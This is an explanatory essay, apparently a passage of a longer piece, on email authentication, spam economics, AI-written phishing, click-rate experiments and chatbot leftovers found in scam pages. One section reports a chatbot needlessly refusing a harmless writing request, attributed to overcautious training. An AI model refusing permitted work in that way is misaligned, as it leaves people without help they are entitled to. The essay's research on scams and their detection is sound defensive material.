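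3. **DMARC (Domain-based Message Authentication, Reporting and Conformance).** The receiving server checks whether a domain that passed SPF or DKIM matches the one the reader sees. If none does, the server looks up what the owner of the visible domain wants done with the message: nothing ("none"), delivery to the spam folder ("quarantine") or refusal ("reject").

*Forward Pass* (2023) points out that SPF and DKIM don't establish that the visible sender really sent the message. A criminal can use their own domain in the envelope sender address and a bank's in the visible From line, and the message will pass SPF. DMARC catches this mismatch, but it doesn't catch a criminal who registers a domain that looks like the bank's, because that domain really did send the message.

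Authentication still helps because it lets a provider keep a separate record for each domain, much as a platform can consider an account's history. If a shop has sent wanted mail for ten years, the provider can trust verified mail from it, and a forger can't exploit that trust. A spammer with a new domain can pass every check, but the domain starts with no reputation and soon gets a bad one.

Passing the checks is therefore weak evidence of honesty. Security Magazine's *62% of phishing emails can bypass DMARC verification checks* (2024) takes its headline figure from Darktrace's analysis of 17.8 million phishing emails. Cloudflare found that 89% of unwanted messages passed authentication checks, and notes that attackers often send through Microsoft or Google. Both companies sell email security, so they have an interest in showing that the standard checks aren't enough. Their samples may also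 lack forged mail that providers had already refused, which would make the shares too high. But high shares are unsurprising, since the checks only establish where a message came from.

A failed check is more informative, though forwarding and faulty settings can also make legitimate mail fail. For years, most domain owners didn't ask receivers to act on a failure. According to *Revisiting Email Spoofing Attacks* (2018), only 4.6% of the million most popular domains had a valid DMARC record in 2017, and 0.6% had a "reject" policy. Länge and colleagues cite a measurement showing that, by 2025, about half of the domains on a similar list had DMARC, but fewer than 20% had a policy of quarantine or rejection.

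Their own study tracked 100,000 popular domains daily from April to December 2025. At the start, 55% had a valid record, but about half of those records gave recipients no protection. Some owners had protected the main domain but set the policy for subdomains to "none". A criminal could then invent a subdomain, such as one beginning with "support", and send mail from it.

### The bulk-sender rules

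Large mail providers eventually made authentication compulsory for bulk senders. Kumaran (2023) announced in *New Gmail protections for a safer, less spammy inbox* that from February 2024 anyone who sent more than 5,000 messages a day to Gmail addresses would have to authenticate them, let recipients unsubscribe with one click and keep spam complaints below a limit. Yahoo introduced similar rules. Mailgun, an email delivery company, gives the complaint limit as 0.3% of messages. Under Google's *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, a domain that meets the definition of a bulk sender even once remains one permanently, even if it later sends less.

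Microsoft joined in May 2025. Enforcement was lenient at first. Google made it stricter from November 2025, according to Proofpoint, an email security company. But the providers accept a DMARC policy of "none", so a company can comply without asking anyone to block forgeries of its name. During Länge and colleagues' study, the share of domains with a DMARC record rose from 55.6% to 58.4%. The share whose owners requested both reports and the rejection of all forgeries rose from 13.1% to 14.8%.

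By October 2024, Gmail users were receiving 65% fewer unauthenticated messages, or 265 billion fewer that year, according to the Google figures in Valimail's *Google stats show why DMARC and email authentication matter*. Google had earlier required all mail to Gmail to carry some form of authentication, which had already reduced unauthenticated messages by 75%. These figures don't measure fraud, because a phisher who starts to authenticate lowers the count as much as one who stops sending.

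Counts of phishing show no obvious drop. The Anti-Phishing Working Group (APWG), an industry body that collects reports of phishing, counted 3.76 million attacks in 2024 and 3.8 million in 2025, according to its *Phishing Activity Trends Report* for the last quarter of 2025. In the second quarter of 2026 it counted 1.07 million, 10% more than in the first. But APWG counts websites, which criminals can also advertise by text message, and no one can know how many there would have been without the rules. Phishers may have switched from forging names to using their own domains, which would leave the total unchanged but make it harder to impersonate a bank exactly. No one seems to have published a measurement of the rules' effect on fraud itself.

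### Three banks

A spammer whose domain has a bad reputation can buy another for less than a dollar. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for a part of the business that was harder to replace. They collected almost a billion web links from spam between August and October 2010, some of them from infected computers they ran in a laboratory. Their software visited the advertised sites and grouped similar pages. They identified 45 sales programmes behind the shops for medicines, imitation luxury goods and pirated software. These programmes typically paid spammers a commission and handled payments and deliveries.

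The researchers then attempted 120 purchases, each with a different prepaid Visa card. The card issuer's records showed which bank had handled the seller's side of the payment. Only 13 banks handled the 76 purchases that were authorised. Three of them handled payments for more than 95% of the goods, weighted by the volume of spam. This figure assumes that all the sites in a programme used the same bank, and the repeat purchases supported that assumption with only two exceptions.

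| What the seller needs | How concentrated it was | Cost of replacing it |
|---|---|---|
| Infected computers to relay web traffic | Millions available | $5 to $200 per thousand |
| Domain names | One Russian registrar had almost 40% | Often under $1 each |
| A bank that accepts card payments | Three banks served over 95% | Setup fees and days or weeks of delay |

The table shows why concentration isn't enough. One registrar held a large share of the domains, but a seller could easily switch to another. Banks were harder to replace because few would knowingly take such risky customers, and the bank and the card network both had to approve a new account, usually with a payment processor involved. Even among intermediaries, Levchenko and colleagues found none that would provide an account in less than five days. Better writing doesn't speed up a bank's checks, whereas a spammer can change a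 phrase in seconds without anyone's permission.

Over the next four months the researchers kept placing orders. Many programmes still used the same bank, and those that switched nearly always chose another from the original group, with only one new bank appearing. But hardly anyone was trying to close these accounts at the time, so the sellers had little reason to move. Words like "free" had likewise stayed common in spam before filters were widespread.

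### When the accounts came under attack

A fairer test came in late 2011, when brand owners began to complain to the card networks. The owners bought a counterfeit product, traced the seller's bank and asked the network to act. In *Priceless*, McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues (2012) followed 40 programmes over two years, placed 429 successful orders and obtained the dates of about 170 complaints. In all but a handful of cases, the seller's account disappeared within 30 days of a complaint. The table shows what happened when the researchers next tried to buy after an account went out of use.

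| Result | No complaint (185 accounts) | Complaint (48 accounts) |
|---|---|---|
| Payment through the same bank | 36% | 10% |
| Payment through another bank | 45% | 69% |
| No further successful purchase | 18% | 21% |

After a complaint, sellers changed banks much more often than they stopped selling. For medicines, purchases stopped less often after a complaint (13%) than without one (18%). For software, the figures were 38% and 18%, though the 38% represents only six accounts. One large software company complained about each new account used by sellers of pirated copies, and several programmes closed. McCoy and colleagues attribute the difference to this persistence. Even a successful move to a new bank could be expensive, because banks commonly held back 10% of a risky seller's revenue for three to six months and could keep it if the account closed. The amount held back was probably more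 than $1 million in many cases.

The sellers adapted. Two programmes that sold software dropped the complaining company's products, which left it with no grounds for further complaints, and continued selling other brands. Pharmacies disguised themselves in the payment system as grocers or cosmetics shops. The share of their transactions carrying the wrong business code rose from about 10% in 2010 to about 70% by mid-2012. Like disguised words in spam, the false codes created a new telltale sign, because using them is a serious breach of the card networks' rules. Some sellers tried Bitcoin, by all accounts without success at that time.

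Shops that sell pills to strangers need a bank to handle their card payments, and few banks are willing. This shortage doesn't directly hinder phishers who steal passwords, because they don't need to take card payments.

Sellers also tried to identify investigators before charging their cards. Some telephoned new customers, while others demanded a driving licence or a prescription. This put off real buyers too, and one spammer complained that only about 10% of orders were going through. Some of the purchases in the table may therefore have failed because sellers recognised the researchers, rather than because the sellers had lost their banks. According to McCoy's *Bullet-Proof Credit Card Processing*, by 2016 dishonest payment processors were using ordinary anti-fraud software to screen out test purchases and sharing blocklists of suspected investigators.

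## Spelling and grammar mistakes in phishing

Bad spelling was one of the best-known signs of phishing, even though a phisher can correct a misspelled email far more quickly than a pill seller can find a new bank, and the fraud works just as well without the mistake.

People, rather than machines, made the spelling and grammar mistakes that gave phishing away. Language models rarely misspell a word, so the tell disappeared as soon as fraudsters started using them. A popular tell can fail quickly when a cheap tool corrects the mistakes it depends on. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and by April 2025 language models were writing about half the spam in one large collection.

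### Why phishing contained mistakes

*Robust ML-based Detection of Conventional, LLM-Generated, and Adversarial Phishing Emails* (Kulal, Arannonu and colleagues, 2025) reproduces a typical example. The message claimed that the travel company Expedia wanted to charge $829,49 to the recipient's account at Regions, an American bank, and it contained the misspellings "settlment" and "apayment". People in much of Europe write decimals with a comma, so the scammer may have been working in a second language. The missing "e" in "settlment" looks like a typing mistake made in haste.

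"Apayment" could be a mistake too, but phishers also join words on purpose to get past filters, much as spammers disguised "Viagra". Kulal and colleagues therefore built a filter that splits joined words and corrects spelling before it classifies a message. This undoes the disguise, but it also means the filter can't use the mistakes as evidence of phishing.

It is unclear how reliably spelling and grammar mistakes ever indicated phishing. Kulal and colleagues cite an earlier system that looked for faulty grammar and syntax and reached 97% accuracy, but such figures depend heavily on which honest emails the phishing is compared with. In their own data, employees at the energy company Enron wrote all the honest emails between 1997 and 2002, while the phishing dates from 2005 onwards. A program could partly separate the two by subject and period, without learning much about fraud.

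### Herley's false-positive argument

Another explanation is that an unconvincing message can make a scam more profitable. Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, starts from an online catalogue of scam emails, of which 51% named Nigeria as the source of the money and 34% named another West African country. Since many people associate Nigeria with scams, a scammer who is lying anyway could more sensibly claim to be from Switzerland. Herley, a Microsoft researcher, doesn't accept that the scammers are stupid, because the scam takes inventiveness and skill in manipulation.

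In Herley's explanation, sending the first email costs almost nothing, but every reply starts a long correspondence. Someone who replies, writes back and forth for a week and then realises that it is a scam is a false positive for the scammer, who has wasted a week's work.

Let *d* be the share of people who would eventually pay, *G* the net gain from each of them, and *C* the cost of pursuing someone who won't pay. Pursuing *N* people brings in, on average,

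*N* × (*dG* − (1 − *d*)*C*).

This is positive only if *d* is greater than *C*/(*G* + *C*). If one person in 100 would pay, the gain has to be more than 99 times the cost. Herley guesses that perhaps one person in 10,000 or 100,000, or even fewer, would fall for the Nigerian scam, so pursuing everyone would be ruinous.

The scammer therefore has to be selective and loses some people who would have paid. In one of Herley's examples, the scammer can tell a payer from a non-payer 90% of the time, and the gain is nine times the cost. If 10% of people would pay, the scammer profits most by pursuing 82% of the payers and 18% of everyone else. If only 1% would pay, the best strategy is to pursue 34% of the payers and 1.3% of the others. A tenfold drop in the share of payers thus reduces the number of victims by a factor of 24.

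A scammer can't see who is gullible, but the wording of the first email can filter out people who aren't. Most people laugh at a story about stolen millions and delete the email, and the few who answer are unusually likely to pay.

The table uses invented figures. A million people receive the email, 20 of them would pay if pursued, and each payer is worth $2,000.

| | Believable email | Outlandish email |
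|---|---|---|
| Replies from people who would pay | 18 | 10 |
| Replies from people who wouldn't | 5,000 | 200 |
| Profit if each wasted conversation costs $20 | −$64,000 | $16,000 |
| Profit if each wasted conversation costs 10 cents | $35,500 | $19,980 |

At $20 per conversation, the believable email finds more victims and still loses money.

Herley's paper is about the scammer's story, but people often extend its argument to spelling mistakes, which could also put off careful readers. The argument fits password phishing poorly, because a fake login page deals with every visitor automatically. A sceptic who opens the page and leaves creates almost no work for the phisher, so the phisher has little reason to scare sceptics away. Second-language writing, haste and filter evasion seem likelier explanations for the mistakes in most phishing.

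Herley also didn't send two versions of an email to test the argument. flyingpenguin's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, a critical blog post, objects that victims fall for scams because of specific biases rather than general gullibility, and calls the reasoning close to a tautology. The first objection does little to weaken the argument, since the arithmetic works whatever makes people pay, as long as the email puts off non-payers more than payers. The second is more serious because, without a test of a plainer email, any wording that scammers keep using can be called a good filter.

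### When conversation becomes cheap

The bottom row of the table shows what Herley's reasoning predicts if AI can hold the follow-up conversation. At 10 cents per wasted conversation, the believable email earns more, and with these figures it keeps that advantage up to about $3.33. Below that, the scammer does better by writing for a wider public and letting software deal with the doubters. If *C* falls to zero, pursuing everyone is profitable as long as anyone would pay. Herley regards ordinary spam as close to that case.

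Automating the conversation also weakens a defence that Herley proposed, wasting scammers' time with people who only pretend to be interested. In one of Herley's calculations, reducing the share of payers from one in 100 to one in 1,000 cut the number of victims by a factor of 45. Language models could play many of these pretend victims, and *Send to which account?* (2025) evaluates a system of this kind. But if the scammer's side is automated too, each exchange wastes very little of the scammer's time.

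Scammers can already buy some of the necessary software. *Deceptive by Design* (Di Girolamo, 2026), a study for the non-profit research group C4ADS, examines tools used in scam compounds in Myanmar and the Philippines, guarded sites where workers, many of them trafficked, defraud people abroad. C4ADS and the Associated Press interviewed scammers, and C4ADS then downloaded some of the tools and analysed their code.

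One tool, KT Smart Translation, combines Google Translate, DeepL, ChatGPT and the Korean service Papago, which together cover more than 100 languages. A worker logs in to social media accounts through the tool and can chat with several targets at once in different languages. It can also translate the chat logs into Chinese for supervisors. Di Girolamo concludes that operators can now recruit workers regardless of their language skills, which removes one of the main reasons for bad grammar.

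The same program includes a chatbot, based on OpenAI's GPT-4, that helps the worker play a role. It stores facts the worker enters about a profession and suggests replies. The chatbot is useful in "pig butchering", where a scammer builds trust over weeks or months before proposing a fake cryptocurrency investment. Another tool, SCRM Champion, handled messages on 15 platforms and could generate automatic replies. A 2024 advertisement for an engineer to build it listed translation into the target's language and back as a requirement, presumably to check quality.

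Code and advertisements show what a tool can do, but not how many scammers use it or how natural the messages sound. The suppliers are also hard to study. KT hides its owners, and the company behind SCRM Champion shut down in December 2025, blaming hackers. The scam compounds still hold very many people, so AI has evidently not eliminated the cost of conversation. Forced labour may already have made that cost low enough for scammers to pursue people who would never have answered a letter about Nigerian millions.

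### How much malicious email AI writes

The best measurement comes from *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails* (Hao, Tran and colleagues, 2025). Researchers from Columbia University, the University of Chicago and the security company Barracuda analysed hundreds of thousands of malicious emails that Barracuda had detected between February 2022 and April 2025.

There was no certain way to tell who or what had written each email, so Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) measured the detectors' false positives on emails from before ChatGPT's release, which people had almost certainly written. It also tested the detectors on AI-written emails generated for the study.

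All three detectors showed the AI-written share of emails rising steadily after ChatGPT's release. The most precise one put that share in April 2025 at at least about 51% for spam and 14% for business email compromise, in which a criminal poses as a manager or supplier to obtain a payment. The sample contains only emails that Barracuda caught, so it would miss AI-written messages that were good enough to get through.

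Hao told Columbia Engineering that attackers were mainly using AI to reduce typos and grammatical errors, not to change their strategies. They also used it to write several versions of the same message. A careless scammer may still paste in a chatbot's apology, which can reveal the use of AI even though it is spelled correctly.

Security vendors have published much higher figures. Chen and colleagues cite an industry report that found "signs of AI use" in 82.6% of phishing emails. This could include messages that a person wrote and a program only polished, and the figure means little without the detector's false positive rate. A detector that recognised every AI-written message but also flagged 30% of human-written ones would report a share of 65% when the true share was 50%. Phishing is also a different category from spam or business email compromise, so the 82.6% doesn't directly contradict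 Hao and colleagues.

*Send to which account?* repeats another popular figure, from the security company SlashNext, which reported in 2023 that malicious phishing emails had increased by 1,265%. News coverage linked the rise to ChatGPT, but the figure measures growth in the number of emails detected, not the share that AI wrote. A vendor's count can rise because it gains customers, improves its filters or meets one very large campaign. Vendors, including Barracuda, also sell protection against the threat they measure, but Barracuda's academic partners calibrated the detectors on mail from before ChatGPT.

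Honest people also use AI to correct their writing, so mistakes have probably become rarer in both phishing and honest emails. Suppose that 50% of phishing emails and 10% of honest ones used to contain a mistake. A mistake then multiplied the odds of phishing by five, and a clean message cut them by 44%, because 50% of phishing emails were clean compared with 90% of honest ones. If the shares with mistakes fall to 10% and 5%, a mistake still doubles the odds of phishing, but a clean message cuts them by only 5%. Good spelling should therefore no longer reassure readers, although they can still be a little suspicious of bad spelling.

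### Whether better writing catches more people

Correct spelling makes phishing harder to recognise by its mistakes, but that doesn't mean more people fall for it. Chen and colleagues warn that most studies only check whether AI-written phishing looks plausible, and far fewer measure whether people click, disclose information or pay.

*A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam et al., 2026) measured clicks among about 7,700 employees of a German university as part of its security training. Everyone received advance warning of a phishing exercise.

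| Email | Delivered | Clicked |
|---|---|---|
| Same text for everyone, written by people | 1,918 | 4.1% |
| Same text for everyone, written by AI | 1,735 | 3.7% |
| Personalised by AI | 3,177 | 10.0% |
| Personalised by a researcher | 99 | 24.2% |

When the emails were not personalized, the AI-written one had no advantage over the human-written one. The human-written email was a standard training template about passwords, while the AI-written one was an invitation to a survey. The comparison is therefore not a direct test of spelling, but fluent AI text was clearly not enough to make people click.

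Personalisation made a bigger difference, though probably less than the table suggests. Only people with information about them online could receive a personalised email. When the researchers sent standard emails to some of these people, click rates ranged from 3.3% to 7.6%, mostly above the averages in the table. The AI-personalised emails cost about three cents each, while the researcher took about seven minutes per email.

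*Lateral Phishing With Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier experiment on about 9,000 employees at another university, found that AI-written emails were at least as effective as those written by communications professionals. The apparent sender, the relevance of the message and its urgency influenced recipients most.

The most widely quoted click rates come from a much smaller experiment on spear phishing, which means phishing tailored to a particular person. Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models’ ability to automate spear phishing*, recruited 101 people, mostly through universities. The participants gave their affiliation and field of work and expected "targeted marketing emails". The researchers randomly assigned them to four groups:

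- **Control, 12% clicked.** The email was real spam, which the researchers had toned down until mail programs accepted it.
- **Human experts, 54% clicked.** The email invited recipients to join a research project with a limited number of places.
- **Fully automated AI, 54% clicked.** OpenAI's GPT-4o searched the web for information about each person, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote an email based on it.
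- **AI with human help, 56% clicked.** The same system produced the emails, but researchers could correct the research or the text.

Each group had about 25 people, so 12% is three people, and the difference between 54% and 56% is too small to be meaningful. Both models date from 2024, so the results show what outdated AI could do.

The AI emails referred to the recipient's own projects and interests, while the control email mentioned only a seminar, so the gap between 12% and 54% doesn't measure the effect of better grammar. About 40% of the people in the two AI groups said personalisation had made them trust the message, and nobody in the control group did. The most common reason for suspicion was the sender, whose address belonged to a domain set up for the experiment.

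A visible fault may not always put people off. In 11 of the 24 expert emails, a link accidentally appeared in expanded form, and eight of those recipients (72%) clicked, compared with five of the other 13 (38%). With such small numbers the difference may be chance, but without the accident the experts might have done worse than the AI.

The earlier experiment in *Devising and Detecting Phishing Emails Using Large Language Models* (2024), also led by Heiding, had 112 participants. Emails by GPT-4 alone had a click rate of 30–44%, compared with 69–79% for emails that people wrote using an expert method. The AI emails had improved by the second experiment. The researchers would have left 71% of them unchanged, compared with 25% of those from 2023. But the click rates don't establish that AI caught up with experts within a year or so. The two experiments used different emails and participants,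 and the experts' click rate was much lower in the second, so the rates aren't directly comparable.

The difference in cost is clearer. Researching a person and writing an email by hand took about 34 minutes, while the automated system did both for about four cents. Heiding and colleagues estimate that automation can make phishing up to 50 times more profitable. However, they leave out the time it takes to turn a click into money, and Herley's argument depends on that kind of effort.

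### Judging a message by its intent

If spelling mistakes no longer reveal phishing, detection can rely on the purpose of the message instead. Heiding and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet the sender's address, subject and text of 381 emails and asked how likely each was to be suspicious. The model caught 97.25% of the phishing emails and wrongly flagged none of the legitimate ones. It often cited the sender as a reason for suspicion, as the human participants had. In a smaller test, models also gave sensible advice, such as confirming a request through another channel.

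The 97.25% means the model missed ten of 363 phishing emails, all of them ordinary ones from public collections. It caught every AI-written and expert-written email, so fluent writing didn't help the attackers here. But AI systems wrote 301 of the 363 from similar instructions, so the set is less varied than a real inbox. GPT-4o did much worse on the same emails. It caught only 15% of the AI-written ones from the experiment with real people and wrongly flagged two legitimate messages.

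The absence of false positives is also weak evidence of a low false positive rate, because the set contained only 18 legitimate emails. A model that wrongly flags 15% of legitimate emails would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of making no mistakes on 18 of them. In a large mail system, where fraud is rare, even a rate of 1% could produce more false flags than correct ones.

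## Chatbot phrases and code habits left in scams

AI-written text can expose a scam even when every word is spelled correctly, because a language model's reply often includes sentences meant for the person who requested the text. A scammer who doesn't read the reply publishes those sentences too. Kaspersky's researchers collected examples in 2024, most of them from fake cryptocurrency pages. Models have since improved greatly, but security companies were still finding leftovers in live scams in 2026.

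### Apologies on fake cryptocurrency pages

Most of the pages Kaspersky collected imitated a cryptocurrency exchange or a wallet, which is the software that controls access to the currency. One page about logging in to the exchange Crypto.com contained the sentence "as an AI language model, I cannot provide specific articles on demand", followed by made-up instructions. Models of that time could write articles, so the refusal probably came from training that teaches models to decline some requests and sometimes makes them decline harmless ones. By contrast, a fake page for the exchange KuCoin contained a statement that the model couldn't log in to websites, which was true.

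A page aimed at MetaMask wallet users included an apology for an earlier reply that had missed the required word count. Securelist thinks a program probably checked the length of each reply and automatically requested another, because a person formatting the text would likely have noticed the apology. The scammer may instead have asked for a longer article by hand.

A page imitating the exchange STON.fi had the apology in its meta tags, which describe a page to search engines. Someone, or more likely a program, had asked the model for a description without supplying keywords. The model's output was a polite request for them, which the scammer published as the description. Visitors don't see meta tags on the page itself, but a search engine may show the description under its link.

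Other pages included the model's knowledge cutoff, the date up to which its training text was collected. Many models' answers include this date when a question may depend on later events. A fake page for the Rocket Pool service showed September 2021, one for the exchange Coinbase showed January 2022, and one for MetaMask, from the same campaign as the Coinbase page, showed January 2023. Securelist uses such notices to estimate when scammers created a page and how long a campaign lasted.

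These estimates are rough because the cutoff gives only the earliest possible date, and people may use a model for years after its training data end. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so any text from it that mentions a September 2021 cutoff was written at least 14 months after that date. Two cutoffs in one campaign suggest that the scammers changed models, but the cutoff in a model's output can also be wrong.

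The table shows where each feature comes from and what a better model would probably change.

| Feature | Why the model produced it | Likely effect of a better model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal to write an article | Training to decline some requests | Fewer needless refusals |
| Statement that it can't log in to a website | Inability | Disappears if the model can use websites |
| Apology for a missed word count | Inability | Becomes rarer |
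| Request for missing keywords | A sensible reply to an incomplete request | Little change |
| Knowledge cutoff notice | Inability, and training to mention it | Rarer if the model can search the web |
| "Delve" | Training style | Other favourite words replace it |

The first five reached the public because scammers were careless. "Delve" isn't a mistake, so even a scammer who reads the whole page may see no reason to remove it.

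None of these features proves fraud by itself. Securelist notes that chatbot phrases also turn up in marketplace reviews and academic papers. But an exchange is unlikely to publish a login page containing a chatbot's refusal, so a refusal there is much stronger evidence of fraud than the same refusal in a product review.

### The decline of "delve"

Nobody seems to have measured how long "delve" remained common in scams, but there are good figures for scientific writing. In *Human-LLM Coevolution*, Geng and Trotta (2025) counted words in almost 1.3 million paper abstracts from 2018 to 2024. "Delve", "intricate" and several similar words became much more common after ChatGPT's release, then began to decline in April 2024, just after researchers publicly linked such words to AI.

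Another research group attributed the decline to GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. Geng and Trotta object that a drop caused by the new model would have come later. They think authors were choosing or editing the output to avoid suspicion. "Significant", another word that ChatGPT favours, continued to grow more common. It was already so ordinary that few readers would take it as a sign of AI.

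Newer models have dropped some of these words. In *Beyond Via*, Geng, Dong and Poibeau (2026) had older and newer models rewrite 2,000 abstracts from before ChatGPT, and found that the newer models had abandoned "delve" and "intricate". When writing titles, newer models favoured "via" and "beyond", which also became more common in real titles from 2025. A list of AI words from 2024 would therefore miss much recent AI text and still flag people who have always liked "delve". Detectors trained on large samples of AI text don't depend on a few well-known words, but they have other problems.

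Scammers have the same AI tools as scientists and more reason to hide their use of AI. Telling the model to avoid telltale words can help them hide it, but only partly. When Geng and Trotta told GPT-4o mini to avoid four words typical of AI writing, the words became rarer but didn't disappear.

### Microsoft's disguised file

Computer code has a style too. On 18 August 2025, Microsoft detected phishing emails sent from a small business's hacked account and made to look like file-sharing notices. The attachment was named to look like a PDF, but it was an SVG, an image format that can also contain program code. Opening it sent the browser to a page with a security check. Microsoft blocked the campaign before its analysts could see the next step, which they expected to be a fake login page.

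The code was disguised with business vocabulary and an invisible business chart. Microsoft's analysts found this unusual and suspected AI, so they asked Security Copilot, the company's AI assistant for security work, whether a model had written the file. Copilot judged this highly likely and gave five reasons:

- **Redundant names.** Parts of the program had long, descriptive English names followed by random characters.
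- **Over-engineered structure.** The code consisted of many neat blocks that repeated similar logic.
- **Generic comments.** Notes in the code used wordy, formal business language.
- **Formulaic disguise.** The code concealed its purpose in several stages, in a thorough and systematic way.
- **Unneeded XML elements.** The file included formal markup that is technically correct but that the attack didn't need.

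None of the five reflects an inability, since the code worked. They are mostly style traces. The comments are also leftovers, because a program runs just as well without them.

Several of the features have other possible explanations. Software that disguises code can also add random characters and repeat the same steps, and drawing programs routinely put an XML declaration at the top of an SVG file. The combination makes AI authorship plausible, but Copilot's assessment doesn't confirm it. The analysts already suspected AI when they asked, and Microsoft doesn't report how often Copilot misclassifies human-written code as AI-generated. The company says only that the attackers "likely" used AI.

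Microsoft's email filter, Defender for Office 365, didn't need to know who had written the code. Microsoft lists the signals behind the block:

- The sender had addressed the email to their own account and put the real targets in the hidden-copy field.
- The attachment was an SVG file with a name that made it look like a PDF.
- The code led to a domain that Microsoft had already linked to phishing.
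- The code was disguised, which was suspicious whoever had written it.
- The phishing site tracked visitors' sessions and collected identifying details about their browsers.

Microsoft argues that patterns in AI-written code can become useful detection signals, but it doesn't list any of Copilot's five reasons among the signals behind this block. Microsoft sells both products, so it gains from presenting AI as useful for analysing and stopping attacks.

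A scam from October 2026 shows the same difference between identifying AI and identifying fraud. Poldrack (2026), in *Digging into an AI-enabled author scam*, describes flattering emails that appeared to come from the bestselling writer David Epstein. Anthropic's model Claude listed several signs of machine writing, such as a greeting that used only Poldrack's surname, praise that resembled a book's back cover, and replies that all followed the same pattern. Its answer also included the warning "None of this is proof." Poldrack also contacted Epstein's office, which confirmed that the emails weren't from Epstein and that many other authors had received similar ones. This established the impersonation, but not whether a model had written the emails.

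### Leftovers found in 2026

*What AI Can't Hide When It Writes a Phishing Email* (KnowBe4, June 2026) described an extortion email that still contained the chatbot's introduction, "Here is the message formatted and divided into sections:". Unlike in the refusals Kaspersky reported, the model had done what the scammer asked. A model that refuses less often could therefore produce more of these introductions.

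KnowBe4 also found a fake Google Cloud billing page whose code contained detailed comments in Chinese and English. The comments explained what the script did and labelled the destination for stolen data. They look more like a model's documentation than notes a criminal would write for personal use, though some criminals document their code.

Some of KnowBe4's other evidence is weaker. It attributes a link with 19 formatting properties to AI because some of them control printed pages and have no use in an email. But web browsers such as Chrome can add the same properties when someone copies text from a web page into an email, so they also occur in ordinary mail. KnowBe4 also cites a fake conversation about lunch, hidden in an email that promised a Walmart reward. It says the messages in the conversation are spaced at exact intervals of seven to eight minutes, but the times it lists (5:08,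 5:14, 5:21 and 5:29) are six, seven and eight minutes apart. The hidden text also repeats a placeholder for the recipient's email address. The scammer may have forgotten to fill it in, or KnowBe4 may have removed a real address, since it also says that the recipient's address appeared 15 times.

KnowBe4 reports "some level of AI assistance" in 86% of the phishing attacks it observed over six months, but doesn't explain alongside that figure how it identified AI assistance or how often its method is wrong. The company sells security training and email protection, so it benefits if customers believe that AI phishing is widespread and that experts can recognise it.

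Other companies found leftovers that are harder to explain away. Nagornov, Geles and Bader (2026), in *DV Exclusive*, describe more than 200 websites that published AI-written slideshows to collect advertising money. The operators had left their complete instructions to the models in the sites' public code. One instruction was to produce photographs that didn't look AI-generated, so anyone who opened the code could see that the photographs were fake. The researchers, who work for DoubleVerify, which sells a tool for avoiding such sites, attribute the mistake to the operators' hurry to expand. Axios' *Fraudsters create 200+ AI slop websites in one operation* (2026) adds that many of the domains had once hosted legitimate content, including one that had belonged to a financial blogger who had died. A filter that relies on a domain's history can therefore miss such a site even when its code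 exposes the operation.

Netcraft's *How the Rise of AI ‘Vibe Coding’ Introduced a New Phishing Shortcut* reports that some fake cryptocurrency pages contain prompt text, sometimes alongside the model's warnings about phishing. Netcraft, which earns money by having fraudulent sites removed, concedes that recognising AI-made websites is "not an exact science".

KELA's *Vibe Coding* (2026) describes fake pages that looked identical to those of a government-related agency. The scammers had built them with Lovable, a tool that makes websites from written descriptions, and had forgotten to replace Lovable's logo in the browser tab. Many honest Lovable users probably forget this too, so the logo means little on a hobby site, but it is much more suspicious on a page that claims to be an agency's official login. KELA, which sells protection against fake sites, also found that the pages were on newly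 registered lookalike domains. These would have been suspicious even with the right logo.

Style traces in code are less certain evidence of AI. Netcraft's *Excessive Emojis as an AI Indicator ✨* recommends looking for emojis in code comments, to-do lists and explanations of obvious steps. But the ready-made phishing kits that criminals sell to each other also use emojis, mainly in the messages that deliver stolen passwords. Netcraft therefore treats emojis as evidence of AI mainly when they appear elsewhere in the code, and expects they may become less common as tools mature. Shoppers don't see these signs. The University of Virginia describes a fake shop for the hair-care brand Davines that appeared as a top sponsored search result and had no misspellings or obvious visual faults.

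Some tells depend on where the victim lives. In *Week 29* (2026), Switzerland's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warns that many signs of AI writing are disappearing, but still lists the letter "ß" as one. Swiss writers use "ss" where Germans write "ß", and models tend to follow the German rule. Scammers who knew this could ask for Swiss spelling. An honest German company would also write "ß", so the letter is most suspicious in a message that claims to come from a Swiss authority. The NCSC advises readers to consider several clues together.

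A page without such clues can still be a scam. Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found phishing pages on AI writing platforms that showed no clear signs of AI. The criminals seem to have used these platforms mainly to host simple pages that anyone could have written.

### Why carelessness outlasts the models

A chatbot's introduction helps someone reading the reply in a chat window, so developers have little reason to train it away. It becomes a leftover only when somebody copies the whole reply. The same applies to Markdown, the symbols that chatbots use to mark headings and bold text. In October 2026, almost four years after ChatGPT's release, Wikipedia's advice page on signs of AI writing listed Markdown among the most common signs of new AI text. Most of the people who leave it on Wikipedia aren't fraudsters, but they make the same mistake of copying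 a chatbot's text without cleaning it up.

Scammers also lose little when a leftover exposes a page. Nagornov and colleagues calculate that an article page cost less than $2.25 to generate, so reading every page could cost more than losing the occasional one. Many leftovers are in code that victims never see, so they probably don't put anyone off. Old spam programs likewise kept sending messages with known faults because their users didn't, or couldn't, update the software.

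Scammers who take care over one part of a scam may be careless with another. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) describes phishing operators, probably engaged in espionage for China, who repeatedly adjusted the tone and regional wording of their emails but left implausible example contact details in the signatures. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the security company Rapid7 copied 1,048 files from a server that a phishing operator had left open. The files included emoji-heavy notes in a typical chatbot format and a file path that pointed to an AI coding tool. The operator also hadn't changed the default login details for the server's control panel.

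Investigators can keep finding leftovers even as they become rarer, if the number of AI-made scams grows fast enough. Netcraft says that reports about one AI website platform rose from fewer than 250 a month in January 2025 to more than 4,000 that October. Suppose the number of AI-made scam pages grew sixteenfold too, from 10,000 to 160,000, while the share detectable by a leftover fell from 1% to 0.1%. Investigators could then find 160 such pages instead of 100. None of the companies reports what share of AI-made scams contains a leftover, so the real trend is unknown.

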